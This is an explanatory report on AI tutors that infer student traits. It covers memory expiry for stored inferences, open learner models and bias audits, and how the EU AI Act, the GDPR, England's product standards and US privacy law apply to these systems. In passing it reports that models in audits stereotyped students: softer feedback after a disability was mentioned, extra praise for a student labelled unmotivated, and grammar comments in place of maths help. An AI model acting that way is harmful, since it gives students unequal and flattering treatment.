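| "Exam on June 12" | The student or the teacher | After the exam |
| "Wants text read aloud" | The student | When the student turns it off |
| "Seems tired" | Asking the student | At the end of the session |
| "Not good with numbers" | No particular answer | The tutor shouldn't store it |

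An expiry date doesn't work if the tutor can renew an entry without new evidence. A language model that writes its own memory notes can do this by copying an old note into a new one. Only new answers or statements from the student should renew an entry, and the answers should come from problems that test the estimate. Watching Sam solve more easy problems, for example, doesn't test a low estimate of his ability, so it shouldn't renew that estimate.

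### Open learner models

An *open learner model* is a student model that the student can see. Researchers such as Susan Bull and Judy Kay have worked on these displays for decades. A basic version shows each skill as a bar that grows as the tutor's estimate rises. Some versions let students edit the estimate, and others make them argue for a change. Mr. Collins, a program that Bull and Helen Pain described in 1995, taught where pronouns go in Portuguese sentences. The student and the program each rated their confidence in the student's grasp of a rule, and they could negotiate when the ratings differed.

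Letting students edit their profiles works well for facts they know better than the tutor does, such as an exam date or a preference for larger text. It works less well for skills, because students who want to finish early can mark themselves as experts. When a student claims a skill, the tutor can set a problem to check it.

In a 2017 paper, Yanjin Long and Vincent Aleven tested whether open learner models, which show students the tutor's estimates of their skills, help them learn. They ran two classroom experiments with 302 seventh and eighth graders who practiced linear equations. In the first, smaller experiment, students who saw and assessed their own skills learned more than students who did not. In the second, the display had no overall effect, but it helped when students shared the choice of the next problem with the tutor, likely because students can act on the information only if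 they have a decision to make. The experiments did not measure whether students found and fixed the tutor's mistakes, so they only partly support open learner models as a safeguard against wrong inferences.

Showing estimates to teachers is risky too, because a teacher who sees a low number may start to expect less of the student. A display that shows the evidence, such as "missed three of five questions on Tuesday", is easier to question than a bare score or a word like "weak".

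The main gap is that a display can show only what the system has stored or measured. TalkTuner, the dashboard described earlier, goes further than most by showing some of the model's internal inferences. A student using an ordinary chatbot cannot correct an inference that the model makes from their spelling but does not record.

### Audits before and after release

A paired audit of a tutor's replies can catch guesses about students that the tutor never records. An audit that tests 300 pieces of student work with ten versions of the student needs 3,000 replies, and generating them costs little compared with building the tutor. Scoring them well costs more because people have to check the scores.

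The company should decide before the audit how large a difference would delay the release, so that it can't explain away whatever it finds. It also needs to repeat the audit whenever it changes the underlying model. After release, it can compare students with similar recent answers and check whether some groups get fewer hard problems. A gap between groups is a reason to investigate but not proof of bias, because real students differ in more ways than the invented ones in a paired audit.

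### A student who discloses dyslexia

Ruth tells the tutor that she has dyslexia and wants the word problems read aloud. The tutor should turn on the audio and store "read text aloud" as a setting. It doesn't need to pass the word "dyslexia" to the model that writes feedback, because Ruth asked only for audio, and in the essay audit, a mention of a learning disability made the feedback less critical. If a lesson tests whether she can read a word, the tutor should read only the instructions aloud, since hearing the word would give away the answer.

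Ruth may also have a legal right to this help. In the United States, Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act and the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA) can entitle a student with dyslexia to support at school. In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires schools to make reasonable adjustments for disabled pupils. These duties fall on the school, so if the school requires students to use a tutor that can't read aloud, it has to give Ruth access another way.

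A guessed diagnosis is different. Suppose Ruth never mentions dyslexia, but the tutor infers it from her spelling. Her misspellings could also come from haste, a phone keyboard, poor teaching or learning English. Under IDEA, a school needs a parent's consent and more than one measure to evaluate a child for a disability. It also can't conclude that the child has a disability if the determining factor is a lack of appropriate teaching or limited English. A chatbot's guess from a few messages meets none of these conditions.

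The tutor can help children with undiagnosed dyslexia without guessing who has it. The best argument for guessing is that many children with dyslexia have no diagnosis, and their parents may not know to ask for an evaluation. But the tutor can offer audio to everyone, and it can tell the teacher that Ruth missed eight of ten word problems and none of the same problems without words. The teacher can then decide whether to refer her for an evaluation.

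The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of a learning companion for students with autism, dyslexia or ADHD that offers text-to-speech and adjustable fonts, but also adapts to each student's "learning styles". A student can ask for text-to-speech or a different font and notice whether it works. Adapting to learning styles has much weaker research support than either of those features.

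### A student whose English looks like a second language

Lena writes, "How I make same the number of down?" She may be learning English, typing quickly or using a translation app. If the tutor infers that she is an English learner, it may switch languages, simplify the mathematics or comment on her grammar instead of her fractions, as models in the audits did.

Her question is clear enough to answer, so the tutor should first explain how to find a common denominator. It can define "denominator" in the same reply, which helps many native speakers too. If she then gets a word problem wrong, the tutor can give her a problem without words. A language menu shown to every student lets her choose another language without the tutor guessing which one she speaks.

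If Lena says she is learning English, the tutor can define more words and use shorter sentences, while keeping every step of the mathematics. The school may also know already, because American schools typically ask what language a family speaks at home and then test the student's English. The Supreme Court ruled in *Lau v. Nichols* (1974) that schools can't leave students who don't understand English without help, and a federal law of the same year requires schools to act to overcome language barriers. The school's test gives Lena a claim to that help, so a tutor's impression of her grammar should at most prompt someone to check whether she has taken the test.

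The rules can't stop the model from reading her message, so it may still simplify its explanation because of how she writes. An audit using messages with dialect and second-language features could measure how often this happens. The fixed problem sequence limits the harm, because her marks, not her grammar, determine what she does next.

### A student the system calls unmotivated

Sam left six of his last ten problems blank and answered two others within three seconds, so the system marked him "unmotivated". The problems may have been too easy or too hard, or he may have been tired or had to share the computer. The label doesn't help the tutor determine which of these explanations is true.

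The tutor can keep the observation until the end of the session and act on it, instead of storing the label. It asks Sam whether the problems are too easy or too hard, or whether he wants to stop, then gives him one harder problem and one easier one. If he solves the harder one, the tutor was boring him. If he misses both, he probably needs a worked example. If the blanks continue over several days, the teacher should see how many there were and when, and can ask Sam about them in person.

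The label could also worsen his tutoring, because the models in the essay audit responded to it with extra praise. A student who skipped problems because they were too easy needs harder ones rather than more praise.

This approach also has a drawback, because some students really do lack interest in most schoolwork, and a tutor that forgets this every night has to relearn it each day. A count of blank answers over the past month would keep the useful part of that memory, and it would fall on its own if Sam started answering.

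### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules according to the risk of each use of AI. It bans some uses outright, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine, including emotion recognition in schools and workplaces. That ban has applied since February 2, 2025. For *high-risk* uses, companies must make sure the system works accurately, and must assess and reduce the risks to people's safety and rights.

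In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the high-risk rules for education. The rules were due to apply from August 2026 but now apply from December 2, 2027, according to the European Parliament's guide *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The delay was partly because the technical standards companies need were late.

Whether a tutor is high-risk depends on what it is for, and much less on what it infers:

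| What the system does | Status under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Judges from a webcam whether students are interested in an online class | Banned |
| Judges boredom from typing rhythm, in an app the school requires | Banned |
| Does the same in an app the student chooses to use at home | Legal, but high-risk |
| Infers low motivation from written messages | Outside the ban |
| Adjusts difficulty to the student's answers | Not high-risk |
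| Writes unit reports that the teacher uses for grades | High-risk |
| Recommends a beginner, intermediate or advanced class | High-risk |

The ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, which means data about a person's body or behavior. In its guidelines on banned practices, the European Commission includes faces, voices and the way someone types, but not the content of written text. It also lists measuring students' motivation as an example of a use that the medical exception doesn't cover. So a school can't use a tutor that labels Sam unmotivated because of his facial expression, but it can use one that reaches the same label from his messages, even though the effect on his lessons would be the same.

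The limits of the ban are unclear. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that the ban covers emotions but not fatigue, although the two can look alike, and that it may or may not cover moods. A company could call its boredom detector a tiredness detector, and a regulator would have to decide which it was.

The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems separate *formative* evaluation, which helps a student improve during a course, from *summative* evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification. Tutors that give feedback and adjust difficulty are formative, so the high-risk rules don't cover them. The rules also don't cover tools that students choose to use for themselves, unless those tools lead to an official credential. Giving a teacher the final say doesn't by itself exempt a system, because the classification depends on the system's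 purpose.

This distinction is hard to apply to a tutor that works with the same student for years. If it keeps Sam on fourth-grade work through sixth and seventh grade, it can affect his later courses as much as a placement test, even if it never grades him. The draft partly addresses this by treating systems that determine the most suitable "course, programme, or training module" for a student to take next as high-risk, which could describe many adaptive tutors. The Commission's draft dates from May 19, 2026, and Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, reports that the final version is due by the end of the year.

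The AI Act therefore doesn't stop a formative tutor from inferring a learning style, a personality or a slow learning speed. The Omnibus makes auditing easier. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the Omnibus also allows companies to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias.

### Data protection and children

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers inferred traits more directly. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. The GDPR defines *profiling* as automated processing that evaluates a person, for example by predicting their interests, reliability or behavior. An estimate of Lena's skill with fractions fits this definition about as well as a note that Sam is unmotivated, so the law doesn't favor either one.

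Students have rights over both kinds of entry. In 2017, in a case about an accountancy exam, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an examiner's comments are the candidate's personal data, so an opinion about someone can count as personal data. Students can ask to see such data and have errors corrected. They can also object when a company relies on its "legitimate interests" as the legal basis for using the data. The Department for Education notes in *Generative AI* that the UK's privacy regulator considers legitimate interests the likely basis for AI products that children use.

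The GDPR sets stricter conditions for using sensitive data, including data on health and ethnic origin. The Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that these conditions also cover information from which someone can deduce a sensitive fact, and in 2023 that they apply whether or not the information is correct. A tutor that guesses dyslexia or ethnicity from a student's spelling could therefore break the law even when the guess is wrong. Learning style, learning speed and motivation aren't on the list of sensitive data, but a note on how anxious a student is might count as health data.

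The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, and its preamble advises against them for children. Moving a student to a lower course may meet that standard, but choosing one fractions problem probably doesn't. The UK loosened its version of this rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 but kept tighter limits for sensitive data.

The UK regulator's Children's code comes closest to a rule against inferred traits. Under the code, online services that children are likely to use should keep profiling off by default unless they have a compelling reason to turn it on, and should protect children from any harmful effects. A tutoring company can argue that it can't teach without estimating skills, but it would have a much harder time showing that it needs a personality profile. The code covers some, but not all, companies whose products schools use.

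### England's product standards

The Department for Education published its standards in January 2025 and added sections on cognitive, emotional and social development a year later. The standards set expectations for suppliers and don't themselves have the force of law, though schools can refuse products that don't meet them. None specifically forbids inferring learner traits, but several limit how a tutor can use them.

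The closest rule is about memory. In *Generative AI*, the department expects products to remember what students write only if it is directly relevant to supporting their learning or necessary for monitoring, and otherwise not to store personal information. Sam's remark about a parking form would not qualify. The department also tells suppliers to test with a diverse range of users and to avoid flattery. It wants products to avoid sentences that begin with "I", which would rule out comments like "I love your story" and the "girls like us" comment in one of the audits.

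Other parts of the standards require suppliers to collect data that can be used to label students. Products have to report how long each student works, how often they ask the tutor to do the thinking for them, and how much they engage with it emotionally. They also have to detect signs of distress in a student's language or behavior. These rules are meant to protect students, and the department says that suppliers may not use information collected for monitoring and safeguarding for any other purpose. A supplier that followed this would report a worrying pattern to a member of staff but not use it to choose the student's fractions problems.

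One standard may limit adaptation to demonstrated skill. By default, it says products shouldn't give complete worked examples and should show a full solution only after the student has made a genuine attempt, which stops students from copying answers. But beginners often learn more from a worked example than from trying a problem they can't start, and the standard's listed exception, reviewing prior knowledge, doesn't clearly cover them.

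### United States rules

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money, so a school can't knowingly use a tutor that gives Black students easier work because they are Black. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals can sue under Title VI only over intentional discrimination. A family would struggle to prove intent if a language model had stereotyped a student because of their dialect.

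The Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment is clearer about asking students for sensitive information than about inferring it. In federally funded programs, a school needs a parent's consent before it requires a student to take a survey that reveals facts such as family income or psychological problems. The law also covers an "analysis, or evaluation" that reveals them, which might include software that infers them, but Congress wrote it with questionnaires in mind.

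The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) covers personal information that companies collect online from children under 13. When the Federal Trade Commission revised the COPPA rule in 2025, it did not add inferred data to the definition of personal information, because the law concerns information collected from a child. An inference can still fall under the rule when a company links it to information that identifies the child. The revised rule also bars companies from keeping children's information indefinitely, which supports expiry dates.

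California's Student Online Personal Information Protection Act, which many other states have copied, bars education companies from building a profile of a student except for school purposes. Under the law, a tutoring company can't sell an advertiser a list of anxious teenagers, but it can use the same profiles to choose their lessons, because teaching is a school purpose.

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) gives parents, and students once they turn 18, the right to see a student's education records and to ask the school to correct anything inaccurate or misleading. These can include records that a company keeps for the school. If the tutor saves a note that Sam is unmotivated, his parents can probably read it and challenge it. If the tutor instead draws the same conclusion from his messages in every conversation and never saves it, his parents have no record to ask for.
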